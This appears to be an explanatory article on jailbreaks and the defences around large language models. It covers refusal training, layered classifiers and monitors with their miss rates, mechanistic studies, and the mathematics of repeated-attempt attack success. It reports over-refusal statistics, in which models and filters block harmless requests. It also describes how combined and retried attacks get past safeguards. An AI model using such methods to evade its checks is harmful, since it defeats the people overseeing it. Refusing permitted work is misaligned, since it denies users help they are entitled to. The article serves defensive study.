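# Why safety training resists well-known jailbreaks, why attackers combine and retry, and what layered defences do about it

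## Safety training, jailbreaks and the layers around a model

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn a good deal of chemistry, biology and computer security from their training text that could help someone do serious harm. Their developers therefore teach them to refuse harmful requests, which is called safety training. It can work by example, by reward, or by having the model reason about a written policy. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to help with a request it would refuse if the user asked plainly. The first famous jailbreaks, which spread on social media after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, were template attacks. These were fixed texts, often role-play scripts, into which anyone could insert any request.

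Leading models now often refuse well-known jailbreak texts. A model may refuse a famous template and several other known techniques when a user tries them one at a time, but still fail when the user puts them together in one input, which is called a combined attack. An attacker whose first try fails can also succeed through repeated sampling, which means trying one request many times, with or without small changes, and keeping any success.

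In the summer of 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the launch announcement for two versions of one model, described a test in which an outside partner sent Fable 5 harmful single-message requests about cyberattacks, with and without any of 30 public jailbreak techniques. Fable 5 complied with none of them. A few weeks later, the nonprofit FAR.AI broke known jailbreaks into building blocks, used software it wrote to recombine them, and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four leading models. According to FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every attack in the test. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed against a reusable attack that cost under $300 to find. Some of the building blocks came from public forums that a person could find in about fifteen minutes.

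### Why a refusal can fail

Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text, which gives it most of its knowledge. Developers then train it to follow instructions, so that it answers a question where a pretrained model might just continue the text. Safety training teaches it to refuse some requests. In *Jailbroken*, an early attempt to explain why jailbreaks work, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) pointed out that these three stages have separate objectives, which can conflict.

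At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one, usually with some randomness. Safety training shifts those probabilities, rather than installing a rule that the model looks up, so that the opening words of a refusal become very likely after a plainly harmful request. Different wording produces different probabilities. In one example from Wei and colleagues, GPT-4 declined to say what tools one needs to cut down a stop sign, but answered when the same question came inside a jailbreak. Safety training generalises imperfectly in large part because it covers far fewer kinds of input than pretraining does.

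It therefore makes sense to speak of a model's refusal rate, as developers do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that Astra, which the company was then preparing for release, refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's lower figure is consistent with its clean record with FAR.AI, because FAR.AI attacked Sol with its safeguards in place, while OpenAI's comparison concerns the refusals trained into the model.

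### One request through a hosted service

A hosted model runs on computers that its developer or a cloud partner controls. Users send text and get text back, and the operator can put other systems between users and the model. Suppose someone asks such a service for help breaking into a company's network. The request's path, described below, is based on what OpenAI and Anthropic have published. The order of the checks varies between services, and several run at the same time.

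The first layer is the account, since the operator may know who is asking and what that account has done before. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model, describes trusted access programmes in which vetted security researchers and life-science organisations get help that other users do not. They are still monitored, and the most dangerous kinds of help remain off limits. For accounts that OpenAI rates as higher risk, Astra refuses a wider range of cybersecurity requests.

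The next layer is the input classifier, a separate model or probe that screens what the user sends. (A probe is a small detector that reads a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally.) Anthropic explains in a customer help page, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, that its checks cover every request and everything else the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memory. A user can therefore trigger a block with text that somebody else wrote. Fable passes most blocked requests to a less capable model, at present Claude Opus 4.8 for offensive hacking techniques and Opus 5 for biology, and tells the user about the switch. Attempts to extract the model's reasoning are blocked outright.

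If the request passes, the model reads the conversation and starts to reply. It can refuse or give a safe part of the answer. It cannot act on the account, and it usually cannot see what the same person tried in another conversation an hour ago.

Other systems monitor the model while it writes. On GPT-5.6 Sol and the cheaper Terra, OpenAI runs probes on the model's activations for higher-risk uses. If the activations suggest that harmful text is coming, the service pauses the reply on the user's screen while a second check examines the content, then either blocks the reply or lets it continue. All conversations also go through a two-step screen. A fast classifier checks whether the subject is biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and anything it flags goes to what OpenAI calls a safety reasoner. This specially trained language model works out where a reply falls in a list of threats and blocks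 high-risk replies.

A monitor that reasons uses a lot of computing power, so a lighter classifier selects what it reads. OpenAI has reported that safety reasoning used as much as 16% of computing power in some launches. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* adds that the monitor sometimes runs while the reply is being produced and intervenes later. This keeps the service fast, but some text may reach the user before the monitor intervenes.

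The output classifier is a separate model or probe that screens what the guarded model writes. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that Anthropic built to work on unfinished text. After every token, it estimates how likely the complete reply is to be harmful, and the reply stops once the estimate crosses a threshold. Because this classifier receives only the reply, it could miss one that makes no sense without the request, so the team trained the input classifier to catch requests for such replies.

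The last layer reviews stored logs after the fact. Automated systems, and in some cases people, look for patterns that aren't visible in any single message, such as an account that keeps returning to the same forbidden task in different words. For Fable 5 and models of similar capability, Anthropic keeps all traffic for 30 days, partly to find attacks that spread over many requests. Log review cannot take back an answer the user already has, but it can lead to action against the account. The measures OpenAI lists are extra monitoring, stricter blocking, loss of access to advanced biology or hacking help, suspension and bans. A business that has built its own product on the model can attach an identifier to each of its users, so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the rest.

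Engineers use the term defence in depth for a series of safeguards that an attack must get past one after another. Sharma and colleagues compare theirs to slices of Swiss cheese, where each slice has holes but the stack works as long as the holes do not line up. It helps if the safeguards are developed independently. OpenAI, for example, says it trains its model's refusals in biology separately from its classifiers so that the two are less likely to fail on the same input.

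One layer of defence can hide a failure in another. Before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, SecureBio, a group that assesses biological risk, tested it with some layers on and others off. One task asked for help evading the checks that DNA-synthesis companies run on orders. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version of the model refused just 2.1% of requests with the biology classifiers off, whereas earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. With the full production safeguards on, the system blocked every request throughout, so an ordinary user would have noticed nothing wrong. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused 100% with the classifiers off. SecureBio argues that this fix mattered because a jailbreak might get past the classifiers and because OpenAI may switch them off for trusted customers.

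### How to count failures

The basic measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests on which an attack succeeds, under a stated grader and number of attempts. If testers try an attack once on each of 200 harmful requests and get 30 harmful answers, the rate is 15%. In automated tests by Sharma and colleagues, a Claude model refused 14% of jailbreak attempts without classifiers and more than 95% with them. If every attempt that isn't refused counts as a success, the attack success rate fell from 86% to under 5%.

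The number of successful attacks depends on the grader, the person or model that decides whether a response counts as a success. Wei and colleagues counted any on-topic answer, whatever its quality, because they wanted to know whether refusals could be bypassed. A grader who counts only answers that would really help a criminal will count fewer successes from the same transcripts.

A universal jailbreak is one reusable attack that works on most harmful requests in a domain. The threshold varies between studies. FAR.AI requires an attack to work on three quarters of requests, while the bug bounty that Sharma and colleagues ran required answers to all ten. Anthropic has since defined a universal jailbreak without a number, as one that lets a user interact with the model as if its safeguards were not there. This leaves room for argument about what counts. Shortly after Fable 5's launch, a hacker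 announced a jailbreak, and Anthropic replied that it was not a real one, as SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported.

Classifiers make two kinds of error. A false positive is a harmless request or reply that the classifier blocks. If it blocks 38 of 10,000 harmless requests, its false positive rate is 0.38%. This is a realistic figure, since Sharma and colleagues' classifiers raised refusals on ordinary Claude traffic by 0.38 percentage points. A false negative is a harmful request or reply that gets through. On a test set for GPT-5.6, OpenAI's monitoring system caught 94.8% of the biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases. At those rates, it would miss 52 of 1,000 biology cases and 194 of 1,000 cybersecurity cases. The test examples were deliberately hard, and many were borderline, so these rates are a poor guide to how often harmful content gets through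 in everyday use.

Over-refusal happens when a classifier blocks a harmless request or the model itself refuses one. Lowering a classifier's threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless work. Anthropic has accepted a good deal of this over-blocking with Fable and, for now, advises against using it for professional biology research. Safety training can involve a similar trade-off. In OpenAI's biology tests of the model without its monitors, GPT-5.6 Sol avoided an unsafe answer on 94.3% of the most severe prompts, down from 95.8% for GPT-5.5, while unnecessary refusals of benign prompts fell from 8.3% to 1.1%.

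### The attacker, and models without outer layers

These rates depend on what the attacker can do. The threat model here is an outsider with ordinary access to a hosted model, who can type anything, read the reply, change the wording and try again, perhaps from a second account. Wei and colleagues gave their attacker roughly these powers, and withheld the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), its training data and the operator's standing instructions. The threat model excludes theft of the weights, employees' abuse of inside access, and prompt injection, in which a third party hides instructions in a web page or file to hijack the model while it works for an innocent user.

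Professional testers often have more information than an outsider would. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI let the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, read the safety reasoner's reasoning, the exact wording of the policy and the classifiers' verdicts in real time. The institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix the ones it received, and the institute expects further testing to find similar ones. We can't tell from this result how much longer an outsider would take without that information.

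A single harmful answer is rarely enough to build a weapon. OpenAI expects that someone trying to misuse biology would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many steps, and that serious help with a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges. This is why developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work across many requests, and why blocking later requests or banning the user can still help after one harmful reply has got through.

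The outer layers are part of the service, so an operator can change them without changing the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the two as configurations of one model with different levels of safeguards. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. When someone runs it on their own machine, the developer has no logs to review and no account to ban, and no classifier reads the text unless that person installs one. The trained refusals come with the download, but a person who has the weights can weaken them by retraining the model. A company that hosts an open model for its customers can monitor it with gpt-oss-safeguard, the open-weight version of OpenAI's safety reasoner, but someone who downloads a model to misuse it has no reason to add a monitor.

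## Why training against known attacks works on those attacks and stops short of others

When a jailbreak template circulates widely, developers can find it on a forum or in their own logs, insert a range of harmful requests into it, and pair each result with a refusal. They add these pairs to the next round of safety training, and can also add the text to the training set of an input classifier. After safety training, the template's wording makes the model more likely to refuse. Because the template's text is fixed, every use of it looks much the same, so the model doesn't need many examples to learn it.

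*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes one way to train against known attacks. The researchers took 100 harmful requests and a jailbroken version of each from a public collection. They gave the plain requests to one copy of the model, the teacher, which refuses them by default. They gave the jailbroken versions to another copy, the student, and trained it to refuse in the same way. They then tested the student on 100 other requests in the same format. A good score on such a test shows that the training works on new requests, but not that it works on new kinds of attack.

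A model may also learn something narrower than its trainers intended. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) examined WildGuardMix, a dataset for training safety filters that contains 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts, all labelled "unharmful". A filter can therefore do well in training by spotting the language of refusal, without checking the rest of the reply. One filter, WG-7B, scored 37.72% on a measure of sensitivity to such wording, against 0.71% in a control condition. Another dataset, Aegis2, includes 5,200 safe replies that explain a danger or offer an alternative, which makes refusal language a weaker clue to the label.

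Such shortcuts also cause over-refusal. For example, a question about Harry Potter's criminal history can trigger a refusal because it mentions crime (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*).

### Two failure modes

Wei and colleagues traced jailbreaks to two failure modes, which researchers still use to classify attacks. In the first, which they called competing objectives, an attacker can add harmless-looking instructions about the form of the answer that are hard to follow while refusing the harmful request. Instruction training makes the model likely to follow them. Once it has begun a cooperative reply, pretraining makes it likely to continue, because text that starts by agreeing rarely turns into a refusal. One such attack worked on 8 of 32 harmful requests to GPT-4. It worked on none when the researchers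 reversed its instructions, so its success depended on what the instructions said, not just on the presence of extra text.

The other failure mode is mismatched generalisation. Safety training is narrower than pretraining, so a model can have abilities that its safety training didn't cover. For example, a model that learned an encoding from web pages, but never saw an encoded request refused, may decode such a request and answer it. Rare languages and unusual output formats can cause the same problem. Wei and colleagues had only indirect evidence for this account because they had no access to the training data for GPT-4 or Claude.

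*Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?* argues that scale alone would fix neither competing objectives nor mismatched generalisation. Competing objectives come from what the training optimises. The objective for InstructGPT, the earlier OpenAI model on which the paper says GPT-4 is based, rewards preferred answers but also penalises drift from the original model and loss of skill at predicting ordinary text. A larger model trained on the same objective still has to trade safety against the other two. Scale can make mismatched generalisation worse, because a larger model may understand kinds of requests that its safety training didn't cover. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to 3% of encoded requests, and 91% of its replies were unclear, mostly because it couldn't read the encoding. GPT-4 could read it and gave harmful answers to 34%.

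Wei and colleagues concluded that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, which they called safety-capability parity. A filter that can't decode a message can't detect that it is dangerous, and human reviewers may have the same trouble. This is a strong argument against relying on a small, separate filter, but a weaker one against a probe that reads the guarded model's own activations, because the model has already decoded the message. Achieving parity therefore doesn't always require a second model of equal size.

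### Claude v1.3 and role play

Wei and colleagues took published material to suggest that Anthropic had trained Claude v1.3, which they tested in the same experiments, to refuse harmful role play. A popular role-play template worked for 75% of the 32 requests on GPT-4 but for none on Claude. The paper's text reports 0% success for all role-play attacks on Claude, but its table shows 9%, or three requests, for one of them. Claude also refused a harmless control request placed in these templates, so it had apparently learned to refuse the role-play format regardless of the request.

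That didn't protect Claude from other attacks. For each of the 32 requests, at least one of the 28 attacks in the comparison got it to answer.

These results date from 2023 and are weak evidence about Claude today, as Fable 5's resistance to all 30 public techniques it was tested against suggests. Developers now have better training methods. They can use another model to invent new attacks during training, and they can train a model to reason about a policy before it answers. They also now routinely measure over-refusal, so a model that refused harmless role play would score worse.

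### Whether the harmful ability remains

Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026), in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, offer a rival explanation. Citing studies of how models learn to reason, they argue that reinforcement learning changes how often a model uses its existing abilities and doesn't create new ones. If so, safety training makes harmful answers less likely but leaves the model able to write them, and an attack only has to make them likely again. In their own test on one open model, combined techniques succeeded more often than single ones, but mismatched generalisation would explain that result equally well.

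There is a mathematical reason to take the idea seriously. Suppose training maximises a reward r(x, y) for giving reply y to prompt x, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. If π₀ is the starting model, the best possible trained model π is

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

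where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. If a refusal earns 7β more reward than a harmful reply, training cuts the odds of the harmful reply relative to the refusal by a factor of e⁷, or about 1,100. No finite reward can cut them to zero. Real training doesn't reach this ideal solution. On an unfamiliar prompt, the trained model may also behave as if the difference in reward were much smaller, which is where mismatched generalisation comes in. So the two accounts are compatible: one concerns what remains after training, and the other where training has suppressed it least.

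*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2024) summarises experiments by Lee and colleagues on a model trained not to produce toxic text. The training had added a small offset, spread across the model's layers, that steered it away from toxic answers. The toxic knowledge was still there, and the researchers could make the model produce toxic text again.

Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, studied small models that had learned to reason about safety from the written reasoning of stronger ones. A small model's token probabilities were closer to those of the original model, before this training, when it gave an unsafe answer than when it gave a safe one. Many prompts that produced an unsafe answer on one try produced safe answers on more than half of eight tries. The researchers then generated eight replies to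 each prompt and kept the one whose internal representation least resembled the original model's. This cut the attack success rate by 28% to 35% on three benchmarks, while choosing a reply at random made almost no difference. The method also lowered average scores on a maths test by 7.6% and on a general knowledge test by 11.4%.

### Whether jailbreaks share a mechanism

If all jailbreaks worked through the same internal mechanism, training or monitoring aimed at it could stop attacks nobody had seen before. Developers would have to deal with each type separately if the mechanism differed from type to type. Researchers have looked for a shared mechanism in models' activations, and their results at first seem contradictory.

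Ball and colleagues found signs that different types of jailbreak share a mechanism in four open-weight chat models. For each type, they averaged the difference in activations between requests with the jailbreak and the same requests without it. They then subtracted this "jailbreak vector" from the model's activations while it answered. They tested each vector on jailbreaks of its own type and of other types, using only examples that had worked before. Success fell from 100% to an average of under 14% for every vector, and below 5% for most. Subtracting a random vector left the success rate at 57% to 71%.

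The vectors worked across both of Wei and colleagues' failure modes. However, Ball and colleagues left out attacks that used encodings, which are among the clearest cases of mismatched generalisation, so their result may not extend to such attacks.

In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) came to the opposite conclusion. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and trained probes to predict, from a model's activations at the end of the prompt, whether a jailbreak would succeed. On types of attack included in training, the probes were right at least 70% of the time in all five models, and over 80% in three. On types held out of training, they often did worse than guessing. Kirch and colleagues infer that different jailbreaks rely on different features, though they accept that jailbreaks may share a feature their probes couldn't detect.

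These two experiments measured different things. A probe has to detect what makes one attack succeed and another fail. Subtracting a jailbreak vector may just make the model more likely to refuse, whatever the type of attack. So attacks plausibly start in different ways but all end by preventing a refusal.

*HARC* (2026) offers some support for this. It tracked one internal signal for the harmfulness of a request and another for refusal. A role-play template suppressed the refusal signal and left the harmfulness signal intact. An automated rewriting attack did roughly the reverse, and an attack disguised as code suppressed both. The harmfulness signal came back while the model was writing its answer, but in the successful attacks it came back too late to stop the model from complying. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) also cites work in which some jailbreaks weakened refusal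 without reversing the model's judgement that the request was harmful. A monitor that reads activations during the answer could use the harmfulness signal even when it returns too late for the model itself to refuse.

Zhang and colleagues used another common pattern to detect jailbreaks. In the models they studied, a jailbreak prompt's activations start close to those of plainly harmful requests and move towards those of harmless ones in later layers. They trained their detector only on harmless prompts. Across ten attacks on Llama 2 7B, it would rank a random jailbreak as more suspicious than a random harmless prompt about 94% of the time.

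Part of the weakness may also come from how models represent text, not just from their safety training. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested 33 jailbreak strategies on 20 open-weight models. A jailbreak's strength on one model better predicted its success on another when the two models represented harmless prompts more similarly. They conclude that jailbreaks exploit flaws in these representations as well as gaps in safety training. Similar models often have similar safety training, which could explain part of the pattern, but jailbreaks also transferred better after the researchers used harmless text to make two models more alike.

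Most of this evidence comes from models with 14 billion parameters or fewer. Outsiders can't run the same experiments on leading hosted models because they can't see the activations.

### Teaching a model the rules

Conventional safety training gives a model many labelled examples and leaves it to work out the rule behind them. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced a method that teaches the rule directly. OpenAI starts with a reasoning model (one that writes out a chain of thought before answering) that has had no safety training. It gives this model prompts with the relevant safety policy and collects chains of thought that refer to the policy. A second model, also given the policy, filters out poor examples. OpenAI then removes the policy text from the prompts and trains the model on the remaining examples, so that it has to recall the rules itself. Reinforcement learning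 then rewards answers that comply with the policy.

This should generalise better than memorised refusals because the model can work out the purpose of a request before deciding whether to answer. In OpenAI's example, a user sends o1, an early reasoning model, a request in a simple letter cipher, with instructions meant to make the model comply. In its chain of thought, the model decodes the message, finds that the user wants to hide payments from the police, checks this against the policy and refuses. The attack relies on the model's ability to decode the cipher, and the model uses the same ability to detect it, which is a form of safety-capability parity within a single model.

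o1 resisted a standard set of jailbreaks better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro did, and also did well on a test of over-refusal. But as the commentary *On Deliberative Alignment* pointed out, people had designed those jailbreaks for models without this training, so the test showed how o1 handled old attacks and not how it would handle attacks written with its reasoning in mind.

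The instruction hierarchy addresses competing objectives more directly. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compared language models to an operating system in which every program runs with full privileges, and proposed that a model should follow the more privileged instruction when two conflict. OpenAI's current version ranks the model provider's system message highest, followed by the application developer's instructions, the user's instructions, and text from tools such as web search.

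*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) defines which replies a model may give when its instructions come from roles of different rank. The procedure starts with all possible replies and goes through the roles from highest rank to lowest, keeping only the replies that satisfy each role's instructions. If a role's instructions would leave no replies, the procedure skips them. A user can therefore get a poem by asking for one, but not a PIN that the system message protects.

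OpenAI trained GPT-5-Mini on simple conflicts of this kind, such as keeping a password secret or always including a certain word. An attacking model wrote messages meant to make GPT-5-Mini break the rule, tried them on the current version and revised them, so the attacks changed as the model improved. A short program graded each answer. OpenAI left jailbreaks out of the training because a program can't grade them reliably. Even so, when the trained model had a safety policy in its system message, its rate of unsafe behaviour was 0.7%, compared with 6.6% before training. Average robustness across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. This is good evidence that a model can learn a general rule from narrow examples.

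The training also had to keep the model from learning to refuse everything that looked forbidden. Some training tasks therefore only looked forbidden, for instance because they involved a password that wasn't confidential, and refusing them counted as a failure. Without these tasks, the average helpfulness score in the safety tests fell from 0.773 to 0.613.

People could still defeat the trained model. OpenAI paid 127 remote workers to attack it and let them refine their attempts. The workers succeeded on 11.7% of tasks, down from 36.2% for the original GPT-5-Mini. Most of the tasks were simple rules like those in training, so these rates don't measure how often someone could get dangerous information. Shida and colleagues add that a combined attack may contain no instruction that contradicts a higher one, which leaves no conflict for the hierarchy to resolve. They suggest that such attacks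 overload the model's reasoning, but they couldn't confirm this because they measured only its answers.

### Does the reasoning make the decision?

The newest evidence is less favourable to deliberative alignment. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, studied four open-weight reasoning models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which has had this kind of training. They trained a simple probe on the activations at the first token of the chain of thought, before the model had written any visible reasoning. The probe predicted whether the model would eventually refuse with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on refusals and on compliant answers) of 76% to 88%.

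They then cut chains of thought short and had the model finish each one several times. After the first 20% of the reasoning, the decision to comply or refuse rarely changed. The text often seemed to weigh whether to comply, but in about 74% of these passages the decision was already settled. Adding reasoning left the model's usual decision unchanged for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and on whether the prompts were harmful. No model got better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Three became more likely to comply, and gpt-oss-20b became more likely to refuse.

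Training on reasoning may still be useful, since it may also change the model's first reaction, which the probe reads. Ri and colleagues acknowledge that some requests are clear enough to need no thought. Reasoning should matter more when the model has to decode or piece together a request to identify what the user wants, and an average over many prompts could hide that benefit. The models tested were also much smaller than the leading hosted ones. Still, a chain of thought that discusses a safety policy is weak evidence that the discussion decided the answer.

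Harmful requests split into fragments remain hard for models to catch even after extra safety training. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested two safety-training methods on a small reasoning model. Both trained versions gave no unsafe answers when the text stated the harmful request directly, but they were less reliable when they had to infer the goal from scattered fragments. They also refused 41.2% and 36.4% of harmless prompts, up from 1.6% before the training. Ri and colleagues found that most other safety methods for reasoning models either had little effect or reduced harmful answers while increasing over-refusal.

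### Counting the combinations

Suppose attackers know 20 techniques and can use any subset of them in a given input. There are then 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible combinations, including the plain request. A developer who trained on every technique alone and every pair would cover 210 of them, about 0.02%. If refusal depends on surface form, and adding one technique can hide the wording that reveals another, a developer can't realistically cover all the combinations with examples.

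The number is an upper limit on distinct attacks, since some techniques can't be combined and others make a request unreadable. When Wei and colleagues used one simple cipher on GPT-4, 62% of the results were unclear. But more capable models can follow more complicated inputs, so more of the combinations may become usable.

A model could also refuse every prompt that used any of the 20 techniques. It would then need to learn only 20 cues, and adding techniques would make an attack easier to catch. But it would refuse many harmless requests too, as Claude v1.3 did with role play.

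If refusal depends on the content sought, the number of inputs hardly matters, because all million ask for the same thing and a model that recognises it can refuse them all for the same reason. The model still has to work out the request from each input, and the attacks in *HARC* that suppressed the harmfulness signal show that this can fail.

Current models seem to respond to both the harm in a request and its wording. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) found that refusal in the small models it studied tracked harm more than alarming wording, yet keywords still triggered refusals of harmless questions. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had clean records in FAR.AI's test, which would be surprising if their defences recognised only familiar wording, though the outer safeguards may be partly responsible.

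## The probability that repeated attempts succeed

Safety training makes refusal likely but not certain, so an attacker who fails once has a reason to try again. Suppose each attempt at a request succeeds with probability p, and the outcome of one attempt doesn't affect the next. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, two attempts both fail with probability (1 − p)², and N attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The attacker needs only one success, so the chance of getting it is

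1 − (1 − p)^N

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is 1%, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of success and 300 give 95%. For small p, the formula is very close to 1 − e^(−pN), so the result depends almost entirely on p times N. A safeguard that cuts p from 1% to 0.01% raises the number of attempts needed for a 63% chance from 100 to 10,000. How much protection that gives depends on the time, money and effort each attempt takes.

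### Requests of unequal difficulty

The formula applies to a single request, but a published attack success rate is an average over many. Suppose that half the requests in a test have a p of 1% and the other half a p of 0.01%. After 100 attempts at each request, the attacker has succeeded on 63% of the easier half and 1% of the harder half, or 32% overall. After 1,000 attempts, the attacker has succeeded on almost all of the easier half but less than 10% of the harder half, or 55% overall. Applying the formula to the average p of 0.505% would instead give 40% after 100 attempts and 99% after 1,000.

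A test with one attempt per request would give both sets the same score. With more attempts, the mixed set has a lower success rate because its easy requests soon succeed and the remaining ones almost never do. Unequal difficulty always lowers the success rate over more than one attempt if the average p stays the same. The probability that all N attempts fail, (1 − p)^N, curves upwards as a function of p, so its average over unequal values of p is higher than its value at the average p (an instance of Jensen's inequality).

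That is reassuring only if the attacker wants one particular answer. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also works out the case in which each attempt uses a request chosen at random. Each attempt then succeeds with probability equal to the average p, and the chance of at least one harmful answer takes the higher values, 40% and 99%. A company that wants to know whether anyone will get anything harmful from its model should use this calculation.

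Real requests differ in difficulty, partly for reasons unrelated to the model. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) ranked 159 harmful requests by how many attempts each one took. For most pairs of models, the rankings had a correlation of 0.6 to 0.8. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) looked at the same data one request at a time. Each request's failure rate fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the retry formula predicts, but for most models the average over all requests fell much more slowly.

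### A Beta distribution of difficulty

Since a real test set has many levels of difficulty, researchers describe p with a continuous distribution. The usual choice is the Beta distribution, which runs from 0 to 1 and has two positive parameters, α and β. Its density is

p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1) / B(α, β)

where B(α, β), the Beta function, makes the total probability equal 1. To find the average failure rate after N attempts, multiply this density by (1 − p)^N and integrate over p. The multiplication only changes the power of 1 − p, from β − 1 to β + N − 1, so the integral is another Beta function:

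average failure rate = B(α, β + N) / B(α, β) = [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × [Γ(β + N) / Γ(α + β + N)]

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to numbers that aren't whole. As N grows, the last bracket approaches N^(−α), which leaves

average failure rate ≈ C × N^(−α), with C = Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)

This is a power law, so making ten times as many attempts always multiplies the failure rate by 10^(−α). The approximation works only when N is large compared with β. When α is 1, the exact failure rate is β/(β + N).

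The parameter α measures how many very hard requests there are. Close to zero, the share of requests whose p lies below some small value ε is proportional to ε^α. If α is 1, requests with a p below one in a million are a thousand times rarer than requests with a p below one in a thousand. If α is 0.2, they are only about four times rarer. A small α therefore means many very hard requests and a failure rate that falls slowly. Ten times as many attempts cut it by 90% when α is 1, but by only 37% when α is 0.2. (Feng and colleagues remark at one point that risk grows quickly when α is small, but their own formula gives the opposite.)

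Each failed attempt makes it more likely that a request is a hard one, which lowers its expected p. Before the first attempt, the expected p is α/(α + β). After N failures it is α/(α + β + N), so after many failures the next attempt has only about an α/N chance of success.

The table below gives the attack success rate for four imaginary test sets. In all of them a single attempt succeeds about 0.5% of the time.

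| Attempts per request | Every p equal | Half 1%, half 0.01% | Beta, α = 1 | Beta, α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 4.8% | 4.8% | 4.5% |
| 100 | 40% | 32% | 34% | 22% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 55% | 84% | 48% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 82% | 98% | 67% |

After ten attempts per request, these sets would look almost the same, but after 1,000 the highest success rate is twice the lowest. For the same reason, an attack that looks weak on one attempt can overtake a stronger one with more attempts. Feng and colleagues saw this happen by the fifteenth attempt with two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini.

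Distributions other than the Beta can also produce the power law. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the average failure rate follows a power law with exponent b if the density of p near zero is proportional to p^(b−1) and, under mild conditions, only if it is. The shape of the distribution elsewhere doesn't affect the exponent. This explains why Llama 3 8B was an exception in the data from Hughes and colleagues. It was jailbroken on every request within the number of attempts allowed, so it had no cluster of requests with p near zero, and the attack success rate rose faster than a power law.

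Some requests may have no chance of success, for instance because a filter blocks every version of them. If a fraction q of requests has a p of exactly zero, the success rate levels off at 1 − q however many times the attacker tries. No finite test can distinguish a p of zero from a p of one in a billion, so the data alone can't show whether a curve that is still rising will reach 100%.

### Whether the curve is a power law

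Hughes and colleagues didn't start from a distribution of difficulty. They plotted success rates for up to 10,000 attempts per request and found that this formula fitted many models well:

−log(ASR) = aN^(−b)

ASR is the attack success rate, and a and b are constants fitted to each model. When the ASR is close to 100%, −log(ASR) is almost equal to the failure rate, and the formula turns into the Beta result with b in place of α. At lower success rates the two differ, so at an ASR of 20%, for example, the failure rate is 0.8 but −log(ASR) is 1.6. Not every model followed the line, and GPT-4o's success rate seemed to rise somewhat faster. Hughes and colleagues suggested that repeated attempts might eventually succeed on any request, but called for more work to confirm it. Under their formula, the ASR approaches 100% for any positive a and b, so a good fit is not evidence for that suggestion.

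Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, reported that the curve can change form. Without an attack, or with a weak one, the failure rate fell as a power law when they sampled more replies. Under a strong attack it fell as a power law multiplied by an exponential:

failure rate ≈ c × N^(−ν) × e^(−μN)

In their explanation, if some requests have a p arbitrarily close to zero, μ is zero and only the power law remains. If a strong attack instead gives even the hardest request a nonzero minimum chance of success, p_min, then μ equals −log(1 − p_min) and the exponential eventually dominates. With a p_min of 1%, at most 0.004% of requests would survive 1,000 attempts. So the crossover depends on how strong the attack is relative to the model. In their experiments, the curve for the small Llama 3.2 3B bent away from a power law under attack, while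 the curve for a stronger GPT model stayed close to one.

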